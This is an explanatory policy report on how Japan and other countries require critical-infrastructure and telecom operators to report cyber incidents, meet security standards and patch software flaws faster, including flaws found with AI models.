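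Suppose a regional telecom company finds an intruder who got in through an outdated remote-access device. The company consults the police and reports the intrusion to MIC and its CEPTOAR, which inform the NCO. The NCO can then compare the report with those from other sectors. If a hospital and a gas company have seen connections from the same address, the three incidents start to look like one campaign, which no sector ministry could have noticed alone. The NCO alerts the other ministries and CEPTOARs, which forward the alert to their operators.

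Recipients of the alert need to know the device model, the attacker's address and what to look for in their logs. They don't need the telecom company's name, so the NCO can leave it out. In the notice, it promises only that it will share information "in an appropriate form" with those who need it. The 2025 law is more precise and provides for three versions of the government's analysis: one that may contain secrets and communications data, one without the communications data, and one with neither, which the government can publish.

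Removing the affected organisation's name from an alert hides its identity less well in a small sector. The law's reporting duty covered only six broadcasters in July 2025, so if an alert mentioned "a broadcaster", the others would have only a few organisations to guess from.

### How ICT-ISAC grew

Japan's telecom companies started exchanging indicators early. *Comprehensive Package of IoT Security Measures in Japan* (Hashimoto, 2018), a presentation by an MIC official, dates Telecom-ISAC Japan to 2002, well before the centres for the financial sector (2014) and the electricity and car industries (2017). In March 2016 Telecom-ISAC became ICT-ISAC and added broadcasters, equipment makers and security companies, with the aim of sharing information across the whole communications field.

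ICT-ISAC had 38 member companies in 2018. It exchanged indicators with American ISACs, so its members could also learn about attacks abroad, and it could pass the indicators on to other Japanese centres. MIC still arranges meetings between Japanese ISACs and their American and European counterparts, and workshops with internet providers from South-East Asia.

Some kinds of sharing needed a change in the law. In May 2018 the Japanese parliament amended the Telecommunications Business Act so that a third-party body could pass information about attacks between telecom companies. If one company identifies a server that is sending commands to infected devices, others can warn their customers or block the traffic. The Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications began new trials in 2022, and in 2026 it was still working out how companies should share and use lists of such servers. The amendment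 evidently left practical questions open, such as how sure a company must be before listing a server.

ICT-ISAC also helps operators understand their legal duties. Its website carries *我が国における能動的サイバー防御法制の動向* (2026), a briefing in which KDDI Research, the research arm of a large telecom company, explains the 2025 law to operators article by article.

### Who must now report in Japan

That law, Act No. 42 of 2025, made part of the voluntary system mandatory from 1 October 2026. The duty applies to operators that the government has designated under a 2022 economic security law and that use certain important computers. There were 257 designated operators in July 2025, including 64 in finance, 23 in water supply, 10 in telecoms and 6 in broadcasting.

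This list differs from the one behind the May notice, although both have 15 sectors. Medicine and local government are critical infrastructure under the notice, but neither was a designated sector in July 2025. A hospital or town hall that suffers a break-in therefore still reports to the NCO at the government's request. It may have separate duties, for instance if personal data has leaked.

Suppliers can also easily misread the rules. The law firm Miyake warns in an August 2026 newsletter, *サイバー対処能力強化法*, that a company may wrongly conclude it has to report merely because it does business with a designated operator.

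Article 4 requires designated operators to register with their sector minister any computer whose compromise could stop or degrade essential equipment, giving the product name and manufacturer. This includes some computers that only connect to that equipment or supply it with data. Operators have six months to register computers they already had on 1 October.

Under Article 5, operators must report incidents that compromise the security of these computers, as well as certain events that could lead to such incidents. Incidents include malicious software, unauthorised access and deliberate disruption, which can include a denial-of-service attack that floods a system with traffic. According to KDDI Research, the government's plans of December 2025 set the lowest threshold for the essential equipment itself, where operators would have to report the arrival of malicious software even if nobody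 had run it. The final guide to the reporting duty, which the Cabinet Office and seven ministries published on 1 October, also covers warning signs on other computers.

A telecom company sends the report to both the sector minister at MIC and the prime minister, so the prime minister does not have to wait for MIC to forward it.

Article 5 sets no deadline in hours or days and leaves the timing to a ministerial order. The December plan called for a first report "promptly" and a detailed one later. In March, KDDI Research was still asking how soon "promptly" meant. The draft reporting forms were still open for public comment on 17 August, according to Miyake, so operators had little time to rehearse with the final versions.

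If an operator fails to report, the sector minister can order it to do so by a set date, and the prime minister can urge the minister to issue the order. The operator risks a fine of up to 2 million yen (about $13,000) only if it defies the order. That is a small sum for a national telecom company, so the order itself and the embarrassment of receiving it may be a stronger incentive to report.

### The public-private council

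Operators would gain little from reporting incidents if they received nothing useful in return. Members of the 2024 panel said that sharing should go in both directions and should not overburden companies. Article 45 of the Act therefore replaces an older, weaker council with a new one. The prime minister sets up the new council with the heads of the relevant government bodies, and adds operators and technology suppliers that agree to join.

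Members receive information that the government would not publish, and the council can ask them for information in return. They must keep what they learn secret, and anyone who leaks or misuses it faces up to two years in prison or a fine of up to 1 million yen. In an ordinary ISAC, members mostly rely on the centre's rules and one another's discretion. Criminal penalties should make intelligence agencies more willing to share, but they may make a company's security staff nervous about passing a useful detail to the contractor who runs their servers.

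The reporting and council provisions are in force. INTERNET Watch's *本日から関連法施行* (2026) confirms that the Act took effect on 1 October. In the NCO's outline, only the oversight commission, which started earlier, and the use of communications data have different starting dates. The government can collect that data only from November 2027. According to Recorded Future, this leaves about 13 months in which the government receives reports without the detection capability that should support them.

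### Voluntary sharing in the United States

American companies share attack data voluntarily, and the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 reduces the legal risk of doing so. A company that follows the Act's procedures, which include removing personal information unrelated to the threat before sharing, is protected from lawsuits over the sharing and from claims that it colluded with competitors. The protection covers sharing with other companies as well as with the federal government, so it also matters to the American ISACs.

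Without the Act, most sharing would still be legal. But a company's lawyers would have to consider the risk each time, and an indicator delayed two days for legal approval may be useless when it arrives.

Congress has kept the Act in force through short extensions, with gaps. It has lapsed twice according to *Congress Has Let the Government's Cyber Info-Sharing Law Lapse Twice* (Bureaucracy Times, 2026), but "a handful of times" in two years according to *Major cyber info-sharing law would get a brief reprieve* (Matishak, 2026). On 8 December 2026, three days before the Act was due to expire, members of the House of Representatives introduced a stopgap spending bill that would extend it again and fund the government until 19 March.

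The Trump administration has repeatedly asked for a multi-year renewal. The main obstacle is Rand Paul, the Republican who chairs the Senate's homeland security committee. Roll Call's *Cyber information-sharing law stuck in Senate stalemate* (2026) reports that Paul will accept a long renewal only if it includes a provision on speech. Paul will lose the chair when Democrats take control of the Senate in January, but the new Congress will still have to find time for the bill.

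A coalition of 35 industry groups wants Congress to extend the liability protection, according to *Companies warn cyber threat sharing could suffer without new legal protections* (DiMolfetta, 2026). The groups want a ten-year renewal in the annual defence bill, according to *Business groups mount fresh campaign for long-term renewal of information sharing law* (Starks, 2026). If the bill passes without it, they will have to ask the next Congress.

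On 1 December, the cable company Comcast, the AI developers OpenAI and Reflection AI, and the Center for Democracy and Technology, a civil liberties group, took part in a panel in Washington on catastrophic risks from AI. Keith (2026) reports in *AI Cybersecurity Risks Put Pressure on Next Congress to Establish Safeguards* that experts urged closer cooperation between AI developers and critical infrastructure providers. This would be valuable because a developer can sometimes see an attacker misusing its model before the target notices anything, but it is harder to write into a bill than a new expiry date.

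The United States has also been preparing compulsory reporting, under a 2022 law. Critical infrastructure operators would have to report substantial incidents within 72 hours and ransom payments within 24 hours, according to SC Media's *CISA to finalize critical infrastructure cyber incident reporting rule in September* (2026). CISA, the cyber agency, had already missed its legal deadline for the detailed rule. The rule was still pending in late September, and important details were uncertain, according to Poireault's *Critical Infrastructure Braces for New Cyber Reporting Rules* (2026).

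### Fear of the consequences

Companies have good reasons to keep quiet about a break-in, because customers may leave or sue and investors may sell their shares. Japanese officials worried that companies were not reporting attacks for fear of hurting their share prices, according to Jiji Press' *Japan to Make Infrastructure Cyberattack Reporting Mandatory* (2024). The United States shields companies from lawsuits over what they report, but this does not protect their reputations. Japan has chosen to require companies to report attacks and to keep secret the information that the government passes on.

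A duty to report works best for events that are hard to hide. A paper for an MIC task force in May 2021 distinguished accidents, which cause serious harm, from incidents, or near misses, which cause no such harm but could easily have led to an accident. Society can reasonably demand a report of an accident and supervise the company afterwards. The purpose of reporting a near miss is to let others learn from it, and staff may be the only people who know it happened. According to the paper, penalties are probably unsuitable for near-miss reports, and Japan's rules for aviation and railway incidents have none.

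Act No. 42 covers both kinds of event. An operator afraid of being blamed may decide that a suspicious login is too minor to report. An honest mistake about what must be reported should not lead to a fine, because the fine applies only after an operator has defied an order. Still, a ministry that wants candid reports of near misses would do well not to use them as evidence in an inspection.

### Operators outside the system

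These exchanges also leave out most small operators. ICT-ISAC's 38 members in 2018 were a tiny part of the communications industry. A small cable company may have nobody who can attend meetings or interpret a list of suspicious addresses, and it has few findings of its own to share.

Recorded Future expects attackers to exploit these gaps, with foreign subsidiaries, suppliers without a reporting duty and individual employees becoming more attractive targets as designated operators get better at noticing intrusions. The total number of attacks may not fall. Recorded Future made this forecast a week after the reporting duty began, but it fits the way intruders already look for the weakest machine.

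The Act lets the government publish warnings for everybody, which helps organisations that don't belong to any association. MIC also supports regional security communities, in which local companies and authorities learn from one another. All 11 regions have one, and in the 2025 financial year they held 21 seminars and similar events and 14 incident exercises. These figures don't show whether members noticed attacks sooner or reported attacks they would otherwise have kept to themselves.

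### Too slow, and too many

An attacker working at the speed of the fastest break-in in AISI's December test could get through 13 networks like the one tested, one after another, before an American operator's 72-hour reporting deadline. Defended networks would probably take longer, but a report that takes three days still mainly helps operators the attacker reaches in the following week.

Two-stage reporting is a partial remedy, because the operator can send what it knows before it understands the whole incident. Indicators, such as a malicious server's address, can be shared even faster. A computer can send the address to hundreds of others within seconds, and their firewalls can block it without anybody writing a report. Recipients must trust the sender, since a wrong address could cut off a legitimate service. Recorded Future judges, with moderate confidence, that the main practical limit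 on Japan's new system will be how quickly the government can connect such indicators, recognise a campaign and warn those at risk.

Sending more alerts doesn't help if nobody has time to read them. INTERNET Watch's *国家サイバー統括室、「もはや情報システム部門だけの問題ではありません」* (2026) reports that by 9 October the NCO, MIC, the economy ministry, the financial regulator and IPA, a government IT agency, had all issued alerts after the autumn's data breaches. A telecom company with a payment business would have had reason to read several of them, and would have had to check whether the requested measures differed.

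The new register of computers could reduce this load. If the NCO learns of attacks on one manufacturer's remote-access device, it could alert only the operators that have registered that device. The register will have gaps because the rules allow exemptions for products that most designated operators use, but an alert about those products would have to go to nearly everyone anyway. In March the government had not decided whether operators must include version numbers. Without them, an operator may get an alert about a flaw it has already fixed.

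*サイバー攻撃事案報告制度の最前線* (Miyake, 2025) describes how a company in the middle of an attack may have to report to the privacy regulator, its sector ministry and the police, which all want much the same information. Japanese ministries agreed in September 2025 on common forms for ransomware and denial-of-service attacks, and planned a single place to submit them. This should free some staff to deal with the attack, though nobody seems to have published how many hours it saves.

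Evidence on whether the whole exchange works may take years. The Act requires the oversight commission to report to parliament on nine subjects, all of which concern communications data or action against attackers' servers, so its reports need not cover the number of incident reports or the speed of the alerts that follow. The government must review the reporting duty about three years after the communications provisions start, around 2030. Until then, the most useful figure would be the time between an operator's first report and the alert to other sectors, which the NCO could calculate from its own records.

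## Binding security standards and how compliance is checked

Before 2026, most of what Japan expected of critical infrastructure operators was voluntary. Operators improved their own security under an action plan shared by government and industry. According to MIC slides dated 8 June 2026, operators have a responsibility under the Basic Act on Cybersecurity to make an effort to protect their systems and to cooperate with government measures. The Act sets no penalty for making too little effort.

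Shimizu and Ishikawa describe two problems with this arrangement besides the lack of a list of named operators. There was no common standard, so protection varied between sectors and companies. The plan also did not cover some companies that the government had designated as essential under the 2022 economic security law. Postal services, for instance, come under that law but were not among the plan's 15 sectors.

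### The standard of 31 July 2026

The government responded with a unified standard for critical infrastructure, which the cybersecurity headquarters adopted at a meeting on 31 July. Takaichi warned ministers there that attackers would not wait for Japan to get ready, and told them to strengthen how operators handle vulnerabilities.

The standard covers 16 sectors: information and communications, finance, aviation, airports, railways, electricity, gas, administrative services, medicine, water, logistics, chemicals, credit cards, oil, ports and post. Information and communications includes telecoms, broadcasting and cable television. Local authorities come under administrative services. With the addition of post, MIC is now responsible for three of the 16. In future, companies designated under the economic security law will in principle also belong to the scheme.

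About once a year, the NCO and the sector ministries draw up an implementation plan that reflects each sector's circumstances and how its existing laws are working. Each ministry identifies its operators in the plan and can then follow them from year to year, see which measures they have not carried out and change its approach.

The standard is based on the assumption that nobody can keep out every attack, so operators must also limit the damage to a tolerable level. Shimizu and Ishikawa summarise the measures as follows.

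| Heading | Main measures for operators |
|---|---|
| Governance | Adopt a security policy, treat cyber risk as a business risk, provide money and staff, set up an incident response team, carry out audits, manage risks from suppliers |
| Identification | Classify information, follow news of threats and vulnerabilities, share information, assess risks, manage vulnerabilities |
| Protection | Control accounts and access, manage encryption keys, make backups and test them, keep logs, secure remote control and cloud services |
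| Detection | Monitor systems continuously and analyse suspicious events |
| Response and recovery | Include cyberattacks and supplier failures in continuity plans, contain and report incidents, restore systems, manage the crisis |
| New technology and threats | Respond to developments such as attackers using AI to work faster and on a larger scale |

The first five headings follow a framework from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), so a company that already uses that framework abroad can reuse much of its work.

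The item on AI is short and open-ended. The NCO gave more detail on 5 August in a 162-page draft guideline, which contains 150 measures according to Jiji Press' *Japan Shows Steps to Protect Infrastructure from Cyberattacks* (2026). *政府、重要インフラ向けサイバー攻撃 対策を統一へ 「サイバー保険」報道と約150項目のガイドライン案を整理* (三村 [Mimura], 2026) reports that operators should plan for faster and larger attacks by people misusing high-performance AI, and should actively use AI in their own defence. They should stop assuming that a closed network, a specialised operating system or an in-house technical design keeps them safe. They should also strictly refrain from paying ransoms.

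Mimura checked the draft and found no separate measure on cyber insurance, although Jiji Press reported that the government was urging operators to take measures including it. A government panel had discussed insurance in March as a way to survive very large losses, but nobody had decided to make it compulsory.

### How the standard reaches an operator

The standard applies mainly to government bodies. Ministries must plan, supervise and improve their work under it. They must also incorporate its contents into their sectors' rules, and the NCO's guideline helps them do so by explaining the measures in detail. Ministries and industry associations then write or revise the sector security standards that operators use.

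Operators are legally required to follow a measure if the ministry puts it in the waterworks ordinance, but are only asked to follow it if the ministry puts it in a guideline. Two operators can therefore face different consequences under the same "unified" measure.

MIC plans to rewrite its guideline for local authorities, for example. The present guideline has nine groups of controls, based on the international standard ISO/IEC 27001, and concentrates on keeping attackers outside the network's boundary. In June MIC proposed keeping the nine groups but adding more on dealing with attackers who get inside, including continuous monitoring, better records of how systems are configured, and emergency plans that fit with the plans for keeping services running. MIC scheduled the changes for October 2026 or later.

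Such revisions can take a long time. The government issued an earlier set of central guidelines for critical infrastructure on 4 July 2023, and the land ministry incorporated it into its security guideline for railways nine and a half months later, on 18 April 2024. The ministry revised the railway guideline again in April 2026, three months before the government adopted the new standard. At the 2023 pace, railway companies would get a version based on that standard in May 2027. AISI estimated in February that the cyber capability of frontier models was doubling every 4.7 months. If that rate continues, it will double twice between the adoption of the standard and the revised railway guideline.

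It is unclear whether the standard took effect on time, because the government does not appear to have published any confirmation. Mimura gives 1 October 2026 as the planned date, and Shimizu and Ishikawa also expected it to start that month. The standard is easy to confuse with Act No. 42, the incident-reporting law, which did take effect on 1 October and covers many of the same companies.

### Britain regulates telecom companies directly

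Britain puts its main duties on telecom companies. Under the Telecommunications (Security) Act 2021, providers of public networks and services must take appropriate and proportionate measures to identify and reduce the risk of a security compromise and to prepare for one. If a compromise happens, they must limit the harm and repair the damage.

Regulations that took effect in October 2022 make these duties more specific. For example, a provider has to install a security patch within a period that suits the severity of the risk. A code of practice adds technical detail and deadlines for companies with a relevant turnover of at least £50 million, with the earliest deadlines for those with at least £1 billion. Smaller providers still have legal duties, but Ofcom does not expect them to follow the code in full, and the regulations exempt the very smallest.

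A company may depart from the code if it can protect its network another way, which helps companies with unusual equipment. Ofcom can demand an explanation, and Ofcom and the courts take the code into account when they judge whether the company has met its duties.

Ofcom can investigate a provider before any attack has occurred. It can demand documents, interview staff, inspect premises and require the provider to test its network. It can also order temporary protective measures before it finishes an investigation. The maximum fine for breaching a security duty is 10% of relevant turnover, or £100,000 a day if the breach continues. A provider that withholds information from Ofcom can be fined up to £10 million. Japan's fine for defying an order to report an incident is much smaller, at 2 million yen.

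Britain still uses voluntary commitments for some problems. Telecom companies are modernising their networks, which could cut off critical infrastructure that depends on older connections. The *Telecoms modernisation critical national infrastructure charter* (2026) lists steps that telecom companies voluntarily promise to take to prevent this. These steps need the cooperation of affected customers, which Ofcom cannot obtain by fining a telecom company.

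### Singapore combines a letter with legal powers

Singapore's Cybersecurity Act of 2018 applies across sectors. Under the Act, the Cyber Security Agency (CSA) designates particular computer systems as critical information infrastructure. Their owners must follow codes of practice, report incidents, assess their risks at least once a year and have their compliance audited at least every two years by an auditor the agency approves or appoints. An owner that disobeys a formal direction can be fined up to S$100,000, and the individual responsible can go to prison for up to two years.

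In its May 2026 letter, the agency asked owners to include administrator accounts, cloud services and dependence on other companies in their review. The Online Citizen's *CSA orders critical infrastructure owners to review cybersecurity as AI threats escalate* (2026) reports that David Koh, the agency's chief executive, wanted the findings to go to the board or its risk committee. If the review found a serious gap, management was to plan how to close it and make "explicit risk acceptance decisions".

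A board can decide to keep an outdated system for another year, but it has to record that decision. If an attacker later gets in through that system, the supervising agency can use the record to see who knew about the risk and what they did about it.

Tan Kiat How, the senior minister of state who announced the letter, said the agency could still use its power to direct owners where necessary, which suggests the letter was not itself a formal order. The press made it sound like one. The Online Citizen uses "orders" in its headline, and Galvez (2026), in *Singapore mobilizes whole-of-country response to frontier AI cyber threats*, writes that Singapore "directed" operators to strengthen their security.

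Louis Chua, an opposition member of parliament, asked whether Singapore's partnerships with organisations that had access to Mythos Preview had already led to repairs, and how the government was helping operators beyond giving them instructions. Tan replied by citing visits to all 11 critical sectors and strong awareness among executives, and said the agency was sharing more threat intelligence with owners. The Online Citizen reports no figure for vulnerabilities fixed. Even a government with strong legal powers may find it easier to show that executives are paying attention than that their systems are safer.

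### European and American telecom rules

The European Union regulates telecom security through its NIS2 directive, adopted in 2022, which member states must write into national law. A provider's management must approve and oversee its security measures, and the provider must send an early warning of a serious incident within 24 hours. For larger providers, national law must allow fines of at least €10 million or 2% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. The United States has no comparable general security standard for telecom companies. In January 2025, after Chinese spies had broken into several phone companies, the Federal Communications Commission interpreted a 1994 wiretapping law as requiring carriers to secure their networks. It withdrew that interpretation in November 2025. CISA's *Cybersecurity Performance Goals 2.0 for Critical Infrastructure* (2025), published the following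 month, contains measurable actions for all sectors and a new part on governance, but the goals are voluntary. American electricity companies do face mandatory cyber standards, which a federal regulator approves and can enforce with fines. The phone company that connects a power company's substations may therefore face much weaker security rules than the power company does.

### What counts as proof

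A supervisor can check compliance by reading documents, sending auditors or testing the systems. For example, a written backup policy shows that somebody in the company intended to make backups, and an auditor can confirm from the records that the computers copied the files each night. Only a test can show whether staff can restore the billing system from those files, and how long it takes.

The wording of a rule affects how easily an auditor can check compliance. When the NCO invited comments on its draft guideline, the Japan Foreign Trade Council (日本貿易会), a business association, asked for more detail on backups. The draft already included offline storage and recovery tests. In its comments of 25 August, the council also asked for copies on different types of media, at another site and in storage that nobody can alter. It cited the "3-2-1-1-0 rule", which gives an auditor five numbers to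 check: three copies, two types of media, one copy off-site, one copy offline or unalterable, and zero errors in the recovery test.

The council also proposed measures for machine accounts and credentials, such as the keys programs use to log in to one another. Attackers increasingly target these, and they need different controls from employees' accounts because a program's password can go unchanged for years without anyone noticing. The council is a business group asking for more rules, but companies that already take these precautions lose little if the government expects them of everyone.

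Audits also become outdated. Singapore's auditors may visit only every two years, while a telecom company changes its network every week. An employee can expose a server to the internet the day after the company passes an audit. Regular scans from outside would catch some of these mistakes, but they would miss weak passwords and poor separation inside the network. Supervisors need both audits and scans, but a ministry that has just received a list of named operators may not have enough staff for either.

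Under the Japanese standard, operators are primarily responsible for auditing. The ministries review progress through the yearly plan, but the standard itself does not give them Ofcom's powers to enter premises or impose fines, so they have to rely on each sector's laws for those. They will therefore probably check some sectors more closely than others, even if the written measures become more alike.

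### Do security rules slow down AI defences?

If attackers use AI, operators will want to use it for defence, but rules written for human-run security may hinder them. Page (2026) reported on 4 June, in *Ofcom examines whether telecoms security rules are slowing adoption of AI*, that Ofcom had said in its AI strategy it would look into this. The regulator asked companies covered by the 2021 Act or by Britain's more general network security regulations how they use AI in defence and whether its requirements create unintended barriers.

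Providers must understand and oversee their security controls, which can make it difficult to let AI tools act on their own. If a tool disconnects a router because the traffic looks suspicious, and engineers cannot explain the decision, the company may struggle to show that it was in control of its network. Its lawyers might then advise it to limit the tool to raising alarms, which would lose much of the speed of an automated response.

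Ofcom's evidence, as Page reports it, is mainly about how fast AI is improving. Ofcom cites AISI research in which models went from apprentice-level cyber skills in 2023 to expert-level in 2025, meaning they could do tasks that normally require more than ten years of experience. Ofcom also notes that newer models make things up less often and are better at identifying their sources, which makes them easier to trust, though doubts about their reliability remain.

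This is a good reason to ask the question, but it doesn't show that the rules have stopped anyone from using a useful tool. To show that, Ofcom would need cases in which an operator wanted to deploy a tool, tested it successfully and gave it up because of a particular requirement. Operators may be cautious because the tools make mistakes, in which case changing the rules would make little difference. Some of the barriers may also be desirable, such as a rule that prevents a poorly understood program from shutting down part of the phone network.

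Six months later, Ofcom does not appear to have published any findings or changed a rule as a result. Page reports that the answers could inform future policy, and that Ofcom planned related work on how companies check their suppliers. That work may matter as much as the original question, because many operators will buy AI defences from outside companies and have to rely on the seller's account of how they work. Ofcom could solve part of the problem without new legislation by explaining what evidence it would accept that a company has an AI tool under control.

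### The case for binding rules, and its limits

The best argument for binding rules is that operators have had good advice for years and many have not followed it. The NCSC's view that good practice could have prevented nearly all of the autumn's incidents supports this. An operator that ignored this advice in 2024 may well ignore another letter in 2026, but its senior managers are less likely to leave security to the IT department if the company faces a fine of 10% of turnover.

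Without binding standards, a telecom company will also probably spend too little on security, because it has less reason to count the losses an outage would cause everyone else who depends on its network than to count its own. A common minimum makes it take some account of those losses, and protects responsible companies from competitors that would undercut them by saving money on security.

Documenting compliance is a heavier burden for small organizations than for large ones. Suppose an operator had to document each of the 150 measures in the Japanese draft once a year, and each took half a day (an invented figure). This would take 75 working days. A national telecom company could give the job to its compliance department, but in a town with a single IT employee it would take up about a third of that person's year and might leave too little time to patch the town's servers.

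Security rules also go out of date. *経産省、産業向けサイバー対策の指針を7年ぶり改訂へ NIST CSF 2.0に合わせ6機能に再編* (春夏冬 [Akinai], 2026) reports that Japan's economy ministry published a draft revision of its industrial security framework on 23 October, the first revision since 2019. The ministry wants to match the six functions in the current NIST framework, released in February 2024. The consultation runs until 21 December 2026. In March, the US federal energy regulator, FERC (2026), approved a new version of a cybersecurity standard for the power grid together with the version that will replace it.

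Fixed deadlines become outdated much faster than rules requiring basic security measures. Knowing what equipment you own, restricting administrator accounts and testing backups were sensible in 2019 and still are. A two-week deadline for installing an urgent patch may have looked strict in 2022, but it is generous if an attacker can turn a published flaw into a working attack within hours. An operator could then comply with the rule, pass its audit and still be exposed for 13 days.

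The British patching rule avoids this problem by tying the time allowed for patching to the severity of the risk. A provider that took two weeks in 2022 may have to act within a day now, without any change in the law. But a flexible rule is harder to enforce, because Ofcom and the provider can disagree about what the risk required. With a precise deadline, an inspector only has to compare two dates. Governments can get some flexibility and some ease of enforcement by putting the general duty in law and the numbers in a code, provided somebody revises the code often enough. Japan's yearly implementation plan could serve this purpose if ministries use it to update the measures as well as to count how many operators have adopted them.

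There is little direct evidence that binding rules reduce break-ins. A simple comparison of incident numbers could even make the rules look harmful, since regulated operators have to look for intrusions and report them, while others may never notice theirs. A better test would compare how quickly similar operators under different rules fix the same flaw or restore the same kind of service. No government seems to have published such a comparison for the period since April 2026.

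The case for a legal minimum is strong for large operators, which can afford to comply and whose failures hurt many other people. It is weaker for small operators if the government doesn't help them comply. Exempting them is also risky, because an attacker can use a small provider to reach its bigger customers. A shared monitoring service or help with replacing an old server would probably do more good for a town or a local cable company than a requirement to document 150 items.

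## Finding and fixing software flaws faster

Frontier models have made repairing known flaws, one item in these standards, much more work. Operators cannot control how quickly other people find flaws in the software they use. They can only install repairs faster and choose carefully which to install first.

### From discovery to repair

Someone who finds a software flaw checks that it is real and privately tells the software's maker. The maker writes and releases a patch, which operators test and install. Until they install it, an attacker who finds the same flaw can use it. By convention, finders keep the details secret for 90 days. If a patch comes sooner, they instead keep them secret for about 45 days after its release, so that users have time to install it.

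AI models have sped up the discovery of software flaws most. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), a progress report of 22 May, states that the company and about 50 partner organisations had used Mythos Preview to find more than 10,000 serious flaws, and that several partners were finding flaws over ten times faster than before. tbreak's *OpenAI's new security AI is only for select cybersecurity teams* reports that Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, used Mythos Preview and other models to help it ship 423 security fixes in April 2026, up from 31 a year earlier.

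People take longer to check reported flaws than AI takes to find them. Anthropic also used Mythos Preview to scan more than 1,000 open-source projects, whose code anyone can read and reuse. The model reported 6,202 flaws that it rated as high or critical in severity. Of the 1,752 that security specialists had checked by 22 May, 1,587 were real, but only 1,094 were as serious as the model had estimated. The checks showed that about one report in ten was a false alarm and more than one in four overstated the severity of a real flaw.

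Repairs were slower still. Maintainers had patched 75 of the roughly 530 high- or critical-severity flaws that Anthropic had reported to them. Many maintainers are volunteers, and some asked Anthropic to slow down its reporting. A serious flaw took two weeks to patch on average, but the true figure is higher if Anthropic counted only finished patches, because that would leave out the slowest repairs.

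Schneier (2026), in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update*, found it odd that almost none of the flaws had a patch, and criticised Anthropic for asking the public to trust figures it could not check. Anthropic says that most of the 90-day periods had only just begun, and that maintainers are overloaded and sometimes patch without an announcement. This explanation is plausible for May, but only later figures, with details of the flaws, would show whether it is correct.

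Companies can repair their own code faster because they don't have to wait for a volunteer. Anthropic's business customers used a public model, Claude Opus 4.7, to patch more than 2,100 flaws in three weeks. Models can evidently speed up patch writing too, although someone still has to review each patch.

Installing the patch is the operator's job, and models help least with this step. A telecom company typically tries a patch on test equipment, then on a few live machines, and installs it on the rest during maintenance windows, usually at night. Verizon's 2025 report on data breaches, which predates Mythos Preview, found that organisations took a median of 32 days to fully fix flaws in devices at the edge of their networks, such as remote-access gateways. They fully fixed only about 54% of these flaws during the year.

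VulnCheck, a company that tracks exploited software flaws, counted 432 flaws whose exploitation first became known in the first half of 2025. In about 32% of these cases, attacks had begun by the day the flaw became public, so even an operator that installed every patch on the day of publication could have been too late.

Old equipment may never get a patch, because its maker has stopped supporting it or gone out of business. For other devices, a patch has to pass through several companies. Mythos Preview found a flaw in wolfSSL, encryption software used in billions of devices, that would have let an attacker set up a convincing fake website for a bank. The maintainers have patched wolfSSL, but each device maker must then add the new version to its own product, and each owner must install the update. An operator may not know that its equipment contains wolfSSL unless the manufacturer supplies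 a software bill of materials, which lists the software components in a product.

### Requests to software makers

Operators cannot repair most of their equipment without the companies that made it, so Project YATA-Shield included a notice to software vendors. Explaining why vendors were involved, finance minister Satsuki Katayama told a press conference on 2 June that she thought only companies such as Microsoft and Apple could do all the testing themselves, according to the Financial Services Agency's *Press Conference by KATAYAMA Satsuki* (2026). Banks rely on outside specialists and have not written all their own code. The same is surely true of most broadcasters and town halls.

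Anthropic has asked software makers to release fixes sooner, make updates easy to install and be more persistent with customers who still run versions with known flaws. But a vendor earns little from repairing a product it sold ten years ago, while the operator bears most of the risk if nobody does. Operators can change this by writing repair times into their purchase contracts, though a small town has much less bargaining power than a national telecom company. Starting in December 2027, the EU's Cyber Resilience Act, as adopted in 2024, requires makers of digital products to provide security updates for a support period that is normally at least five years.

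### When flaws arrive faster than repairs

An operator's backlog of unrepaired flaws follows a simple formula:

backlog after t weeks = starting backlog + (new flaws per week − fixes per week) × t

Suppose a telecom company has 200 unfixed flaws, learns of 50 new ones a week and fixes 55 a week (all made-up figures). After ten weeks, its backlog is 200 + (50 − 55) × 10 = 150 flaws.

Now suppose that discoveries rise by 142%, the increase in serious flaws that Epoch AI found at 21 large organisations in April. The company learns of 121 flaws a week and still fixes 55, so the number of unfixed flaws grows by 66 a week, from 200 to 860 after ten weeks.

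A few months of extra help early in the surge could save the company more than two years of catching up. If discoveries fell back to 50 a week after the surge, the company would reduce its backlog by only five a week and would need 132 weeks, about two and a half years, to get back to 200. If it had doubled its repairs to 110 a week at the start of the surge, the backlog would have reached only 310, and the company could have returned to 200 in less than two weeks.

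The formula assumes steady rates and counts every flaw as the same amount of work. But one update can remove hundreds of flaws, as a Firefox update did in April, and an operator needs to test that update only once. Specialised equipment takes more work if each patch needs its own test and night of maintenance. According to CyberScoop, a joint report by three security groups concluded that organisations are "likely to be overwhelmed" in the near term by attackers who use AI to exploit flaws faster than defenders can patch them.

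A company with 860 flaws in the queue that repairs 55 a week would take almost 16 weeks to reach the newest one if it worked in order of arrival, so it needs a better way to order repairs.

### Which flaw to fix first

Most organisations start with a severity score from 0 to 10 under the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS). The basic score reflects how easily an attacker could exploit a flaw and how badly this would compromise the affected system. It does not reflect what the system is for, so the same flaw gets the same score on a spare test computer and on one that routes emergency calls.

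An operator can add what it knows about its own network. It can check whether attackers are already using the flaw, for instance by consulting CISA's catalogue of exploited flaws, and whether the affected machine is reachable from the internet. It can also estimate how an attack and the repair would each affect service. The NCO gives a similar list in its May notice and also recommends exchanging information about decisions about repairs with industry associations and ministries.

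One way to combine these facts is to estimate the harm of waiting:

expected harm = chance of a successful attack before the repair × customer-hours of service lost in the attack

The table applies this to three flaws at an imaginary telecom company that could leave each of them for a month.

| Affected system | Severity score | Attackers already using the flaw? | Reachable from the internet? | Chance of attack in a month | Customer-hours lost | Expected harm |
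|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Test database | 9.8 | No | No | 0.5% | 20,000 | 100 |
| Central router | 8.8 | No | No | 1% | 1,000,000 | 10,000 |
| Remote-access gateway | 7.5 | Yes | Yes | 30% | 100,000 | 30,000 |

The company should fix the gateway first, although it has the lowest severity score, and the test database last.

Operators use maintenance windows to make repairs when few customers are online. Suppose repairing the router interrupts service for half an hour. During the day, 200,000 customers would lose a total of 100,000 customer-hours of service, ten times the expected harm of waiting a month. At three in the morning, only 4,000 customers would be online, and they would lose 2,000 customer-hours. The company should wait until night to make the repair, but not until the end of the month, and restrict who can connect to the router in the meantime.

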